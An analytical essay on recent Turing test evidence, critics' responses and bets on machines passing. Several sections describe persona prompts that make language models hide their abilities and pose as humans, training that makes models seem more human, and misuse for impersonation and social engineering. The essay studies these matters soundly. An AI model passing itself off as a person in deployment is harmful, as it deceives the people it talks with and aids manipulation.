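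More recent evidence separates them better. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) trained language models specifically to seem human. The researchers started with 557 games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments and asked GPT-5 to list what distinguished the human witness in each. They derived 32 traits from its answers and later kept the 16 most useful. GPT-5 rated every witness on each trait, and a simple statistical model combined the ratings into a humanlikeness score. Brief, casual replies without too much explanation raised the score most, followed by small typing errors and uneven punctuation.

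The researchers then had several models generate conversations, scored the conversations, and trained seven openly available models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. These seven models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Training raised all their scores, but the gain was not clearly related to model size.

Finally, 69 people played a doctor while chatbots played patients. They compared the chatbots two at a time and said which seemed more human. Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, scored 62% after the training and 54% without it, with ties and less certain choices counted as partial wins. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 34%. Yet GPT-4o-mini, which seemed less human, did better than the trained model on both of the emotional-intelligence benchmarks that the researchers used, scoring 61 against 52 on one of them.

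This result suggests that developers can make a model seem more human without making it much more capable in other ways. That needs further testing, because emotional intelligence was the only other ability that Hasan and colleagues measured. With only about 200 comparisons per model, the eight-point gain from training is also suggestive at best. The study doesn't show that a 14-billion-parameter model could pass a Turing test, because participants knew that both patients were chatbots and no human patient took part.

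### Capable models that fail

The clearest evidence that a capable system can fail the test is how much its results depend on being given a persona. The same model, GPT-4.5, won 36% of its games with a simpler prompt and 73% with a persona prompt, so the gap cannot reflect a difference in intelligence.

The instructions given to the model explain much of this. The prompt that Jones and Bergen published in their preprint describes a character who usually answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and leaves out apostrophes. The character speaks only American English, has no wide knowledge of the world and does not pretend otherwise. To follow most of these instructions, a model that can write an essay in many languages has to hide what it can do.

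Turing expected the machine to hide some of its ability, since his imagined witness takes half a minute over a sum and gets it wrong. But the machine he imagined could do arithmetic, discuss poetry and play chess, and had to hide only its speed and accuracy. A machine playing a character who claims ignorance never has to show those abilities.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a related effect in writing for social media. They asked nine openly available models to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained software to distinguish these replies from human ones. Models with extra training to follow instructions, which makes them more useful as assistants, were easier to detect than versions without that training. The largest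 model, with 70 billion parameters, was no more humanlike than the small ones.

Most of the models in that study were small, and software judged them, so the finding may not apply to how people judge the strongest models. Hasan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored lower on humanlikeness than its two smaller versions, and the smallest scored highest. The full-size GPT-5, however, scored higher than both of its smaller versions. Greater capability evidently does not consistently make a model seem more or less human.

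Failures of this kind mostly weaken the evidence from failing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of generally intelligent systems pass with only the simpler prompt, compared with 1% of other systems. A pass would still provide 10 decibans of evidence for intelligence, but a failure would provide only 0.4 decibans against it, because nearly all systems fail. GPT-4.5's poor results without the persona are therefore very weak evidence that it lacks intelligence.

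### When ignorance seems human

When Turing wrote, a good answer to a difficult question would have been strong evidence that a witness was human. In an invented example where 60% of people and 1% of machines can answer a question, a correct answer provides about 18 decibans of evidence that the witness is human. If 99% of machines can answer it, a correct answer provides about 2 decibans of evidence that the witness is a machine, and a wrong answer provides about 16 decibans that it is human. The interrogator can still learn something from such a question, but only if the machine answers as well as it can, because a machine can deliberately answer wrongly to seem human.

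The interrogators in the 2025 experiments seem to have judged partly this way. They rarely asked about knowledge or reasoning, and they were often right when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen suggest that, as computers came to excel at logic and arithmetic, people may have begun to see social intelligence as the human quality hardest for machines to imitate.

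The people who compared Hasan and colleagues' chatbots used similar criteria. Of the 55 who explained their judgments, 24 mentioned natural conversation and 22 brevity. Eighteen looked for typical signs of AI writing, such as long dashes, and 17 for excessive politeness or formality. None of the main themes concerned knowledge or reasoning, although people questioning a pretend patient had little reason to test either.

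These findings are good evidence of how people judge now but weaker evidence that this has changed, because nobody ran the same experiment in 1950. Turing's examples show what he thought interrogators would ask, but ordinary people might have preferred small talk even then, especially in something that looked like a messaging app. Questions about knowledge and reasoning are still useful, since the undergraduates' advantage was largest when they asked such questions.

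If interrogators do reward a casual manner and limited knowledge, the likelihood ratio gets worse, because extra ability no longer helps a capable system to pass, and may even give it away, while a less capable system gains by adopting the right style. Jones and Bergen add that the test's results could change quickly as people's expectations change. For example, long dashes help interrogators spot a model only until somebody tells it to stop using them. A win rate from 2025 may therefore mean something different from the same win rate a few years later.

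### Measuring ability directly

Dennett wanted a quick probe of intelligence because nobody can check everything an intelligent being can do. Researchers now measure many of those abilities directly, which makes the probe partly redundant.

A pass in the Turing test adds little evidence of intelligence if we already know that the model has strong conversation skills. Turing's method shows why. He adds two more facts about the dead man in his example, that his father had died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. With invented statistics, the three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, or 18.1 in total. He could add these numbers only because he assumed that the facts were independent of one another, both among men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. Conversation skills and a pass in the Turing test are not independent in this way. If direct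 tests have already shown that a model writes fluently, knows a great deal and can stay in character, we should expect it to do well with a persona prompt whether or not it is generally intelligent.

Direct tests also give a score for a specified ability. Claude Opus 4.6's 78% on Hager and colleagues' 2026 benchmark measures how well it can tell human witnesses from machines, and Hasan and colleagues' scores measure emotional intelligence. Neither result shows whether a model is generally intelligent, but both are easier to interpret than a win rate, which depends on the model's abilities, its prompt, the interrogator's expectations and the other witness's personality.

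Direct tests can also keep up with new models. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are no longer leading models, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5. Someone who wants to know what AI can do in 2026 would learn more by testing a current model directly than by studying how those two did in conversation.

Jones and Bergen see the Turing test as a complement to benchmarks. Many benchmarks are narrow and use a fixed set of questions, so a model may do well by memorising answers or finding shortcuts. An interrogator can ask new questions and follow up on weak replies, but interrogators in the 2025 experiments rarely used this advantage to test knowledge or reasoning.

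### How much credit the models deserve

Jones and Bergen deny that the persona prompt undermines the pass. In their preprint, they called the question of whether the credit belonged to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt "a distinction without a difference". They argue that every AI system needs some instruction and that people wrote ELIZA's responses too. They add that a developer could train a model to behave like the character without a prompt, and the conclusions would be much the same.

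The published paper takes a more cautious position, which is easier to defend. It still says the models passed, but it treats their failure with the simpler prompt as important.

A prompt can only draw out an ability that a model already has. ELIZA could not have followed the persona prompt, however well written. GPT-4.5 also won more often than LLaMa with the same character to play, so the models must have contributed something. Staying in character while a stranger chooses the topics takes considerable skill with language and some grasp of how a young person might respond.

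A pass is therefore good evidence of that skill. It is strong evidence of general intelligence only if systems without general intelligence are unlikely to have the same skill, and the reply about prompts gives no reason to think they are. If researchers gave the persona to many models of different ability, a pass would become stronger evidence of general intelligence if only the most capable models passed, and weaker evidence if much weaker models passed too.

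Jones and Bergen also reply that every win is over a real person. But the machine wins by seeming more human, which need not involve seeming more intelligent, and a few short messages gave the real people little chance to show intelligence either. Beating them at small talk tells us almost nothing about who would do better at a hard problem. Jones and Bergen largely accept this, suggesting that the test measures humanlikeness rather than directly testing intelligence, and that any evidence it offers about intelligence should be considered alongside other kinds.

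### Standing in for a person

The same games are far stronger evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short text conversation. This conclusion doesn't depend on the quick-probe assumption, because the games test almost exactly that ability.

Turing's method can show how strong the evidence is, this time with real results. Suppose that interrogators choose GPT-4.5 half of the time, as they would if they could not recognise it. The alternative is that they choose it a quarter of the time, roughly as often as they chose ELIZA. Each win is twice as probable on the first hypothesis, which makes it worth 3.01 decibans. Each loss is two-thirds as probable, which takes away 1.76. In the two five-minute experiments, GPT-4.5 with the persona had 185 wins and 69 losses:

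185 × 3.01 − 69 × 1.76 = 435 decibans

The games were not fully independent, but even a tenth of this total would be overwhelming. LLaMa's 49 wins and 59 losses among the undergraduates alone give 44 decibans, which multiplies the odds by more than 20,000. The evidence is much weaker for finer distinctions. If the alternative is that the undergraduates chose LLaMa 40% of the time, the same games give less than one deciban.

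Language models can probably pass the test in languages other than English too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test run in Finnish in May 2026. After each question, judges saw a person's answer and a model's answer side by side and chose the one they thought was the human's. Only 36 people completed the experiment, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

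*Who are you?* (2026) notes that critics have long objected to the Turing test's reliance on deception. That is a fault in a test of intelligence, but it makes the test useful for measuring deception, because a model wins by convincing someone that it is a person. Jones and Bergen warn that people could use such models to spread misinformation or to manipulate someone into revealing information or granting access (social engineering).

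A win rate of 73% shows that the imitation works in a short chat, but it does not predict how many people would fall for a fraud. Victims would be easier to fool than the interrogators in one way, because someone who receives a friendly message from a stranger usually has no warning that a machine may have sent it and no real person to compare it with. But fraud is harder in other ways. The fraudster has to obtain money or a password, perhaps over days or weeks, and could not convincingly pose as a bank official while acting like a bored 19-year-old who claims to know very little.

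It is also unclear who could reliably recognise a machine, since familiarity with chatbots did not consistently help the interrogators. Software such as GPTZero can help with text, but AI judges were worse than people at recognising machine speech. When Li and colleagues asked nine AI models to judge the recordings in their voice study, the models were right 45% of the time on average and the best was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for human listeners.

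Jones and Bergen also describe slower effects of systems that can convincingly imitate humans, which they call "counterfeit people", a phrase from Dennett. People might spend more time with such systems and less with each other, which would give the companies that control the systems influence over what their users believe and do. Convincing imitations could also make people value real conversations less, just as forged banknotes reduce confidence in real ones.

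None of these harms requires a model to be generally intelligent, and some may not require a large one. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to train models for impersonation and manipulation, and that there is no direct way to prevent this. They ran their 14-billion-parameter model on a single server with two graphics cards, and have published the weights of their best model for anyone to download.

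## Who discounted the result, and what had they said before?

Commentators can use even a good reason for giving the test less weight as an excuse. Others accuse them of moving the goalposts if they treat a feat as a sign of intelligence until a machine performs it, and then decide that it never was one. The November 2025 Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this accusation about the Turing test and several other milestones. In it, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Béchard writes that we raise the bar each time AI clears it, and that this is why GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news".

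The accusation that "we" moved the goalposts is hard to check. If the test's admirers did most of the talking in 1985 and its critics did most of it in 2025, the goalposts would seem to have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. People also never generally agreed about the test. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass and what passing would mean. Checking the accusation therefore requires looking at whether particular people changed their views.

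### What would establish the charge

For a named person, three things would have to be true:

1. They earlier accepted the test as sufficient for intelligence, in roughly the form that machines have now passed.
2. They rejected it only after a machine had passed or come close.
3. Their reason was no better supported than it had been before.

The form of the test matters because someone who endorsed a searching interview of several hours has not endorsed five minutes of small talk. The third condition allows for people changing their minds when they learn something new. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue was playing the world champion Garry Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.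 He had accepted the test and dropped it when a machine came close to passing, but he had a new reason, which was that Deep Blue played superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else.

Only critics who deny that passing matters reject the test itself. Much of the criticism of Eugene Goostman in 2014 instead denied that it had passed. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, pointed out that Turing's five-minute forecast described a much simpler test than the full one, and that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled the forecast decades earlier. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) found such dismissals odd, and compared Goostman's success to a weaker football team winning on penalties. The comparison is flawed because a win on penalties is a win under the rules, and two-thirds of Goostman's judges correctly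 identified the human.

### Commentators who doubted the test early

In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the Loebner Prize an "obnoxious and unproductive" publicity campaign and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Hugh Loebner to abolish it. An admirer of Turing's idea could also have criticized the competition, but in a 2013 interview Minsky more or less called the test itself a joke. He died in 2016, before a language model passed it.

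Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also showed little enthusiasm for the test in their standard AI textbook. In the first edition, in 1995, they noted that AI researchers had made no great effort to pass it. By the second, in 2003, they were comparing the test to judging an aircraft by whether pigeons would mistake it for another pigeon. They objected that imitation is a poor goal for research, but that objection doesn't settle whether a machine that passed would be intelligent.

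The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has left the fullest record of earlier criticism. In *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (2013), he complained that programs did well by pretending to be paranoid or making distracting one-liners, and argued that researchers should build intelligence instead of software tuned to an arbitrary test. In the *New Yorker* article *What Comes After the Turing Test?* (2014), he wrote that Goostman's success mainly revealed how easily people can be fooled. In 2017 he wrote in *Scientific American* that Turing's original test "has not withstood the test of time".

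In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus responded to GPT-4.5 by objecting that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean fooling a trained judge for hours. He added that he wouldn't care much even if the test were harder, because it measures human gullibility. He had said much the same when Goostman was the best program, so he doesn't meet the charge's first condition.

But Marcus is wrong in one of his supporting claims, that without the persona prompt "ChatGPT gets beaten by ELIZA". GPT-4o won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two never played each other. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36%. Marcus can fairly use the models' poor results without the persona to argue that the pass depended on presentation. But if the test measures only gullibility, he can't use those results to argue that the models are unintelligent,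 because a failure would be as uninformative as a pass.

The charge comes closer to fitting Marcus on a test that he preferred. His 2013 article recommended the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like the one about the committee and the parade permit. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed them as a test that would be much harder to game, and developed them with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. By 2019, language models trained on similar puzzles were answering more than 90% correctly. Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus then helped write a review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which treated the scores as a lesson about the test, not as evidence that the models had common sense.

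They had promoted a test and discounted it after machines did well, so whether they moved the goalposts depends on their reason. That reason was partly new, because the scores showed that systems could learn to solve the puzzles from large collections of text and similar examples. But the designers had specifically claimed that their test avoided this weakness. People who accuse critics of moving the goalposts have a better example in this episode than in anything Marcus has said about Turing.

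His other alternative, the "comprehension challenge" of 2014, would have a machine watch a television programme and answer questions about it. Marcus wrote in 2025 that nobody had fully built this test, which he thought might cost $25 million to $50 million. He also offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance on it. Until somebody sets the questions and the pass mark, we cannot tell whether he would accept a machine's success.

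### Commentators who had endorsed it

In a 1985 essay, Dennett argued that the test was strong enough as Turing had conceived it, but he complained of "cheapened versions" and warned that people who used them would judge machines too generously. A follower of Dennett could call a few minutes of small talk a cheapened version without changing position. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett warned of the danger of counterfeit people and wanted the law to forbid them. That fear is compatible with either view of what passing the test shows about thinking. He died in April 2024, before the three-party experiments.

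Ray Kurzweil has long treated the Turing test as a real milestone. In 2014 he dismissed the claim that Goostman had passed it, as WNYC reported. He was applying a standard he had agreed to in his 2002 wager with Kapor, which called for hours of interviews. The 2025 experiments do not meet that standard either, so he can reject their results without abandoning the test.

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that we all rely on some form of Turing test to recognise other minds, so he is sometimes counted as a supporter of the test. But he recommended a much more demanding test than conversation. His "Total Turing Test" requires a robot that can do everything a person can do in the physical world, because he thought that words get their meaning partly through contact with the things they refer to. Since 2024 he has applied this requirement, which he set more than thirty years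 earlier, to ChatGPT, arguing that it lacks this contact and so does not understand what it writes.

### What Jones and Bergen changed

Jones and Bergen also described their own result differently over time. In the abstract of their March 2025 preprint, they presented the first empirical evidence that any artificial system had passed a standard three-party test, and concluded that the results had implications for debates about "what kind of intelligence" language models exhibit. In the PNAS abstract of May 2026, they instead concluded that current systems can effectively imitate people in short interactions, and that the results raise questions about "how effective the test is as a measure of intelligence". The title also became more specific, changing "the Turing test" to "a standard three-party Turing test".

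In the first version, the pass is evidence about the models' intelligence, but in the second it is a reason to doubt the test. Weaker results cannot explain the change, since the published paper adds the fifteen-minute experiment, in which both language models passed again.

But Jones and Bergen had expressed this reservation before any of their models passed. The abstract of their 2023 paper referred to the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence", though they defended it as a way to study natural communication and deception. The preprint's discussion also suggested that the test measures humanlikeness, but the PNAS abstract gives the reservation more prominence.

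| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Does the charge fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 1995: mocked the Loebner Prize; 2013: called the test a joke | None (died 2016) | No, an early doubter |
| Norvig | 1995 and 2003: imitation is a poor research goal | 2023: general intelligence has already arrived | No, and he moved towards the machines |
| Marcus | 2013–2014: the test rewards trickery | 2025: models have "sort of" passed, which hardly matters | No for the Turing test, partly for Winograd schemas |
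| Dennett | 1985: strong enough, but beware cheapened versions | 2023: warned about counterfeit people (died 2024) | No sign that he rejected the test |
| Kurzweil | 2002: agreed to a test lasting hours | 2014: denied that Goostman had passed | No, he kept his standard |
| Harnad | 1991: a machine must also act in the physical world | Since 2024: ChatGPT does not understand | No, he kept his standard |
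| Jones and Bergen | 2023: limited as a test of intelligence | 2026: results raise questions about the test | No, only the emphasis changed |

These people are an unrepresentative sample. They left dated statements because they cared about the test, and people who had thought carefully about it were the least likely to accept a short version of the test as proof. The charge may apply better to casual commentators who praised the test for years and then dropped it, but they rarely leave a record that anyone can check.

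### The reception in 2025 and 2026

Brian Christian, a writer who had been a human witness in the Loebner contest, predicted in 2011 that the first year computers passed would be "a historic, epochal one". He thought the following year would be more interesting, because people would have a chance to make a comeback. The response was more muted. In its headline, The Decoder put GPT-4.5's 73% down to "pretending to be dumber", and the article explained that the model passed only after the researchers told it to make typing errors and be bad at maths. This describes the prompt fairly but leaves out the skill needed to stay in character.

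Some of the best-known dismissals came before the three-party results. Celeste Biever's July 2023 feature in *Nature* announced that ChatGPT "broke" the Turing test and described researchers looking for other ways to assess AI. In *Science* in August 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that fluent language, like chess, does not prove general intelligence. Her essay appeared a few months after GPT-4's result in the two-party test, but that timing doesn't settle whether she changed her standard because models had passed. Showing that she did would require an endorsement of the short test from before language models became fluent, and her essay doesn't contain one.

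On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society held a meeting in London to mark the test's 75th anniversary. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that those present agreed the test was outdated, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, describes a "fairly unanimous judgment" from the speakers. Their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because the speakers were invited and the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) had listed the test's relevance and its possible successor among the questions for the panels.

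Their reasons also differed. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who hosted the event, thought Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are so easy to fool. The philosopher Peter Millican said ELIZA had shown that deception was much easier than expected, which somewhat undermined the test. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, wished papers had a half-life and thought Turing's should have been fairly short. Marcus accepted that language models "pretty arguably" pass, but thought this was dangerous because it encourages people to trust them.

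Hall and Millican could have given their reason at any time since the 1960s. The article quotes nothing they said earlier, so it doesn't show whether either of them accepted the short test until 2025, which would make the reason look like a belated excuse. The 2025 results also complicate the reason. Interrogators identified the human in 77% of five-minute games against ELIZA, so people are not so gullible that any chatbot can pass.

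Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that language models show the test to be irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". A pass by an unintelligent machine would discredit the test, but to conclude from this description that the models are unintelligent, one also has to show that no machine that works this way could be intelligent. Dillon also made a historical argument that does not depend on the models being unintelligent. She thought Turing never meant his paper to be taken so seriously, and cited his student Robin Gandy's recollection that he wrote it quickly and regarded it as propaganda.

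Experts at a two-day anniversary conference at King's College, Cambridge, likewise made it clear that the original test was outdated and limiting, according to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025). *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test* (Hawes, 2026), a position paper based on the London meeting, considers how to talk differently about machine intelligence and how to "ask for more from it". Asking for more changes the standard, which is objectionable only if someone had promised that meeting the old one would settle the matter.

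*Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a blog post, defended Turing in response to a *Nature* article that had declared the test dead. It argued that many of the people quoted in the article were too quick to dismiss his whole idea of replacing a hopelessly vague question with one that people could investigate. One can keep this idea without keeping the five-minute chat. A column in Communications of the ACM had taken almost that position after Goostman. It supported judging machines by what they do but called Turing's choice of the imitation game "arbitrary", and noted that a highly intelligent being such as *Star Trek*'s Mr Spock might fail badly.

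### The AI effect and its rival

In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck observed that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. This pattern became known as the AI effect. The title of a 2024 blog discussion, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, states it as a definition of intelligence. Béchard explains it with Hofstadter's argument that people downgrade abilities to mere mechanism once machines acquire them, to preserve what is special about humanity.

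The rival explanation is that when a machine passes, people learn that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) takes this view of Turing tests and says they taught us that human behaviour and intelligent behaviour are not the same. People do some unintelligent things, and doing long sums quickly and correctly is intelligent but not very human.

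Both explanations lead to the same remark, that the task never required intelligence after all, so we can't tell from the remark alone which is right. We can ask whether the speaker points to something specific that the machine's success revealed. Someone who says only that a machine did it, so it can't have been thinking, has learned nothing from the result. But after the 2025 experiments, a critic could point to the persona prompt's effect on the win rates, or to how rarely interrogators asked about knowledge and reasoning, which were real discoveries about how the test works in practice.

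A critic who would have cited a 20% win rate as proof that language models are unintelligent can't dismiss a 73% win rate as meaningless. How a critic would have treated a failure is hard to check afterwards, because few people wrote down in advance how they would interpret both outcomes.

The comparison with chess supports the learning explanation less than it first appears to. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that chess did not require general ability. GPT-4.5 can also write programs, translate and answer exam questions. Its success shows that people can mistake a language model for a human, but not that a machine with few other abilities could do equally well. Hasan and colleagues' small models suggest that one might, but nobody has put them through a three-party test. The experiments so far justify the view that style matters a great deal in a short test, but none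 has shown that passing requires little general ability.

### People who count the pass as evidence

Some people who gave the test little weight were not sceptical about machines. In October 2023, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in the magazine *Noema* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived in its most important respects. They relied on the range of subjects and tasks that a single model can handle, not on a Turing test. Norvig had earlier helped to write a textbook that gave the test little weight, yet he went on to credit machines with general intelligence, which is the opposite of what the AI effect predicts.

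Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a related case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluding that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and include Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments.

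Passing the Turing test is only a small part of their evidence, and most of their argument would stand without it. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they reject a single decisive test and instead consider increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The lowest, "Turing-test level", includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two.

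In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence and that benchmarks are easy to game. Their example of a gamed Turing test is Eugene Goostman, a poor choice because Goostman did not reach 50%. The persona prompt would have been a better example.

Their more substantial objection is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a comparison they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but people frequently withheld judgement when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to answer confidently. They also mention pigeons that learned to recognise photographs containing people, including new ones, though nobody credited the birds with abstract reasoning. These examples show that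 success at one task can mislead. They are less effective against an argument based on success at many unrelated tasks, because a model would need a separate shortcut for each.

Other replies questioned the comparison between people and language models. One in *Nature* objected that the two are not equivalent black boxes, since engineers designed the models and know the principle they operate on. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticized some details but objected more to the question, and noted that the comment moves from general intelligence to AGI as if they were the same.

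Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of moving the goalposts. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that some people have weakened the term until current systems qualify. The same three conditions apply to a charge of lowering the standard. Proving it against Chen and colleagues would require showing that they used to hold the stricter definition and gave it up without a better reason. The reply compares their standard with other people's definitions, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007, which shows that the definitions differ but not that these four changed theirs.

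### What the result contradicts and what it leaves alone

The experiments undercut some sceptical claims. Marcus wrote in 2014 that Goostman's illusion was "fleeting", because its evasions become obvious to anyone who understands how such a program works. That may be true of Goostman, but it does not apply to recent language models and ordinary users. In the 2025 experiments, frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at detecting the models, and fifteen minutes was not long enough to break the illusion. Marcus's 2025 remark that Goostman might beat ChatGPT in a face-off also looks doubtful for a model with a persona. Nobody has tested his claim about trained judges who have hours to ask questions on these models.

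The result also contradicts anyone who inferred that a model could not hold a convincing human conversation with a stranger because it works by predicting the next word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current models can pass, and notes that this makes the dispute between Turing and Searle less hypothetical than it was in their day. Passing the test doesn't resolve the dispute, because Searle granted from the start that a machine could hold a convincing conversation.

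Other doubts concern whether language models can act reliably on their own. In their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that the models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. A Turing test provides almost no evidence about most of these limitations, because the witness only has to answer the next message and the answer doesn't have to be true. Inventing a job and a difficult boss can help a model do well in the test, but inventing a payment while managing someone's accounts would be a failure.

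Only the complaint about depending on people gets some support, because the models did far better once somebody had told them how to seem human. That evidence covers only two models in one kind of task. Researchers would need to test current systems on days of unsupervised work to learn whether they can do it reliably.

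## How did bets and forecasts define passing the test?

Few people in the dispute over the 2025 results had written down beforehand what they would accept as a pass. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor wrote down their criteria in 2002 because they were about to bet on it. Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions into a community forecast, also needs written rules so that someone can decide which predictions came true.

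### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor predicted that none would. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, describes the procedure:

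1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, take two seats on a committee and choose a third member with a middle-ground position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses, whom the judges should not know personally or by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews the machine and the three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total.
4. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human or machine, then ranks them from least to most human.
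5. The committee holds at least three of these trials in a session.

To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. The ranking matters because judges give a separate verdict on each witness. A trusting judge could call all four human, but would still have to rank the machine against the people. A machine indistinguishable from them would meet the ranking requirement more than half the time, because ties count in its favour.

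The interviews are long, but the first threshold depends on only three verdicts. A machine that has a one-in-three chance of fooling each judge would still fool at least two of the three in 26% of trials, if the judges decide independently. Kurzweil's rules also leave out how many trials in a session the machine has to pass. This machine would clear the first threshold in 59% of three-trial sessions if one pass is enough, but in about 2% if it has to pass all three. The committee would have to settle this before the first interview, and the two men's representatives would have opposite interests.

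### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that people have bodies, senses, emotions and awareness, and that most of what they learn from experience is never written down, so a machine that learned from books would lack it. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college-admission test, because he thought the test depended on recalling facts. But he did not believe that a machine without human experiences could fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

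In *Bet 1*, Kurzweil relied on the exponential growth of computing. He expected ordinary silicon chips to match the brain's processing power before 2020. He thought scientists would learn how the brain works by scanning it in ever finer detail, perhaps with devices the size of blood cells. An AI that had mastered basic language could then, he thought, educate itself by reading.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) said Kapor's most compelling argument was the one about unwritten experience. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and could learn by interacting with people. He added that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it would have to defend an invented life story while people can use their own.

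The language models of 2025 fit neither account well. They learned mainly from text, which Kapor thought could not supply the necessary knowledge, and nobody built them by copying the brain region by region. They did well at social and emotional conversation, which counts against Kapor's view. But those conversations lasted fifteen minutes at most, and the models didn't face the determined judge he had in mind. The 19-year-old they pretended to be also beat people who could draw on their real lives, so having to make up a past doesn't seem to be much of a handicap, at least in short games.

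According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil foresaw a long period of dubious announcements that computers had passed. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in May 2026, in *Es científico, trabajó en Google*, that he still expected a pass by 2029 and thought this date might be conservative. That suggests he did not count the 2025 experiments as a pass. But the article drew on a conversation published by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, and he may have spoken some time earlier.

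### A long, informed, adversarial test

In July 2022, Metaculus opened a question with stricter requirements for the participants, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The three adjectives have defined meanings:

- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that every judge and human witness has an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
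- "Adversarial" means that the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the AI and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges "rated the AI as more human than at least 20%" of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, 20% is one person, so the AI passes if half of the judges pick a person as the likeliest impostor, even if the other half all identify the AI. Judges guessing at random among all six witnesses would identify the AI only 17% of the time, so experts could do three times as well as chance and the AI would still pass.

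In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 4 December 2028. By October 2025 it was 10 May 2029, with half of the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. Jones and Bergen released their preprint between those dates, so their results evidently didn't persuade this group that passing a two-hour test against experts was much closer. However, the question had only about 175 forecasters, and some may not have updated their predictions.

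Metaculus forecasters thought an AI was more likely to pass the wager's test than the adversarial one. In October 2025, the community put the chance at 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* The median forecast for the adversarial test implies a chance of only a little over 50% by the same deadline. Different people answered the two questions, but the rules may also explain part of the gap. The wager does not require expert judges, and its rules provide for a final session in 2029, whereas the adversarial question depends on somebody choosing to run such a test and publish the result.

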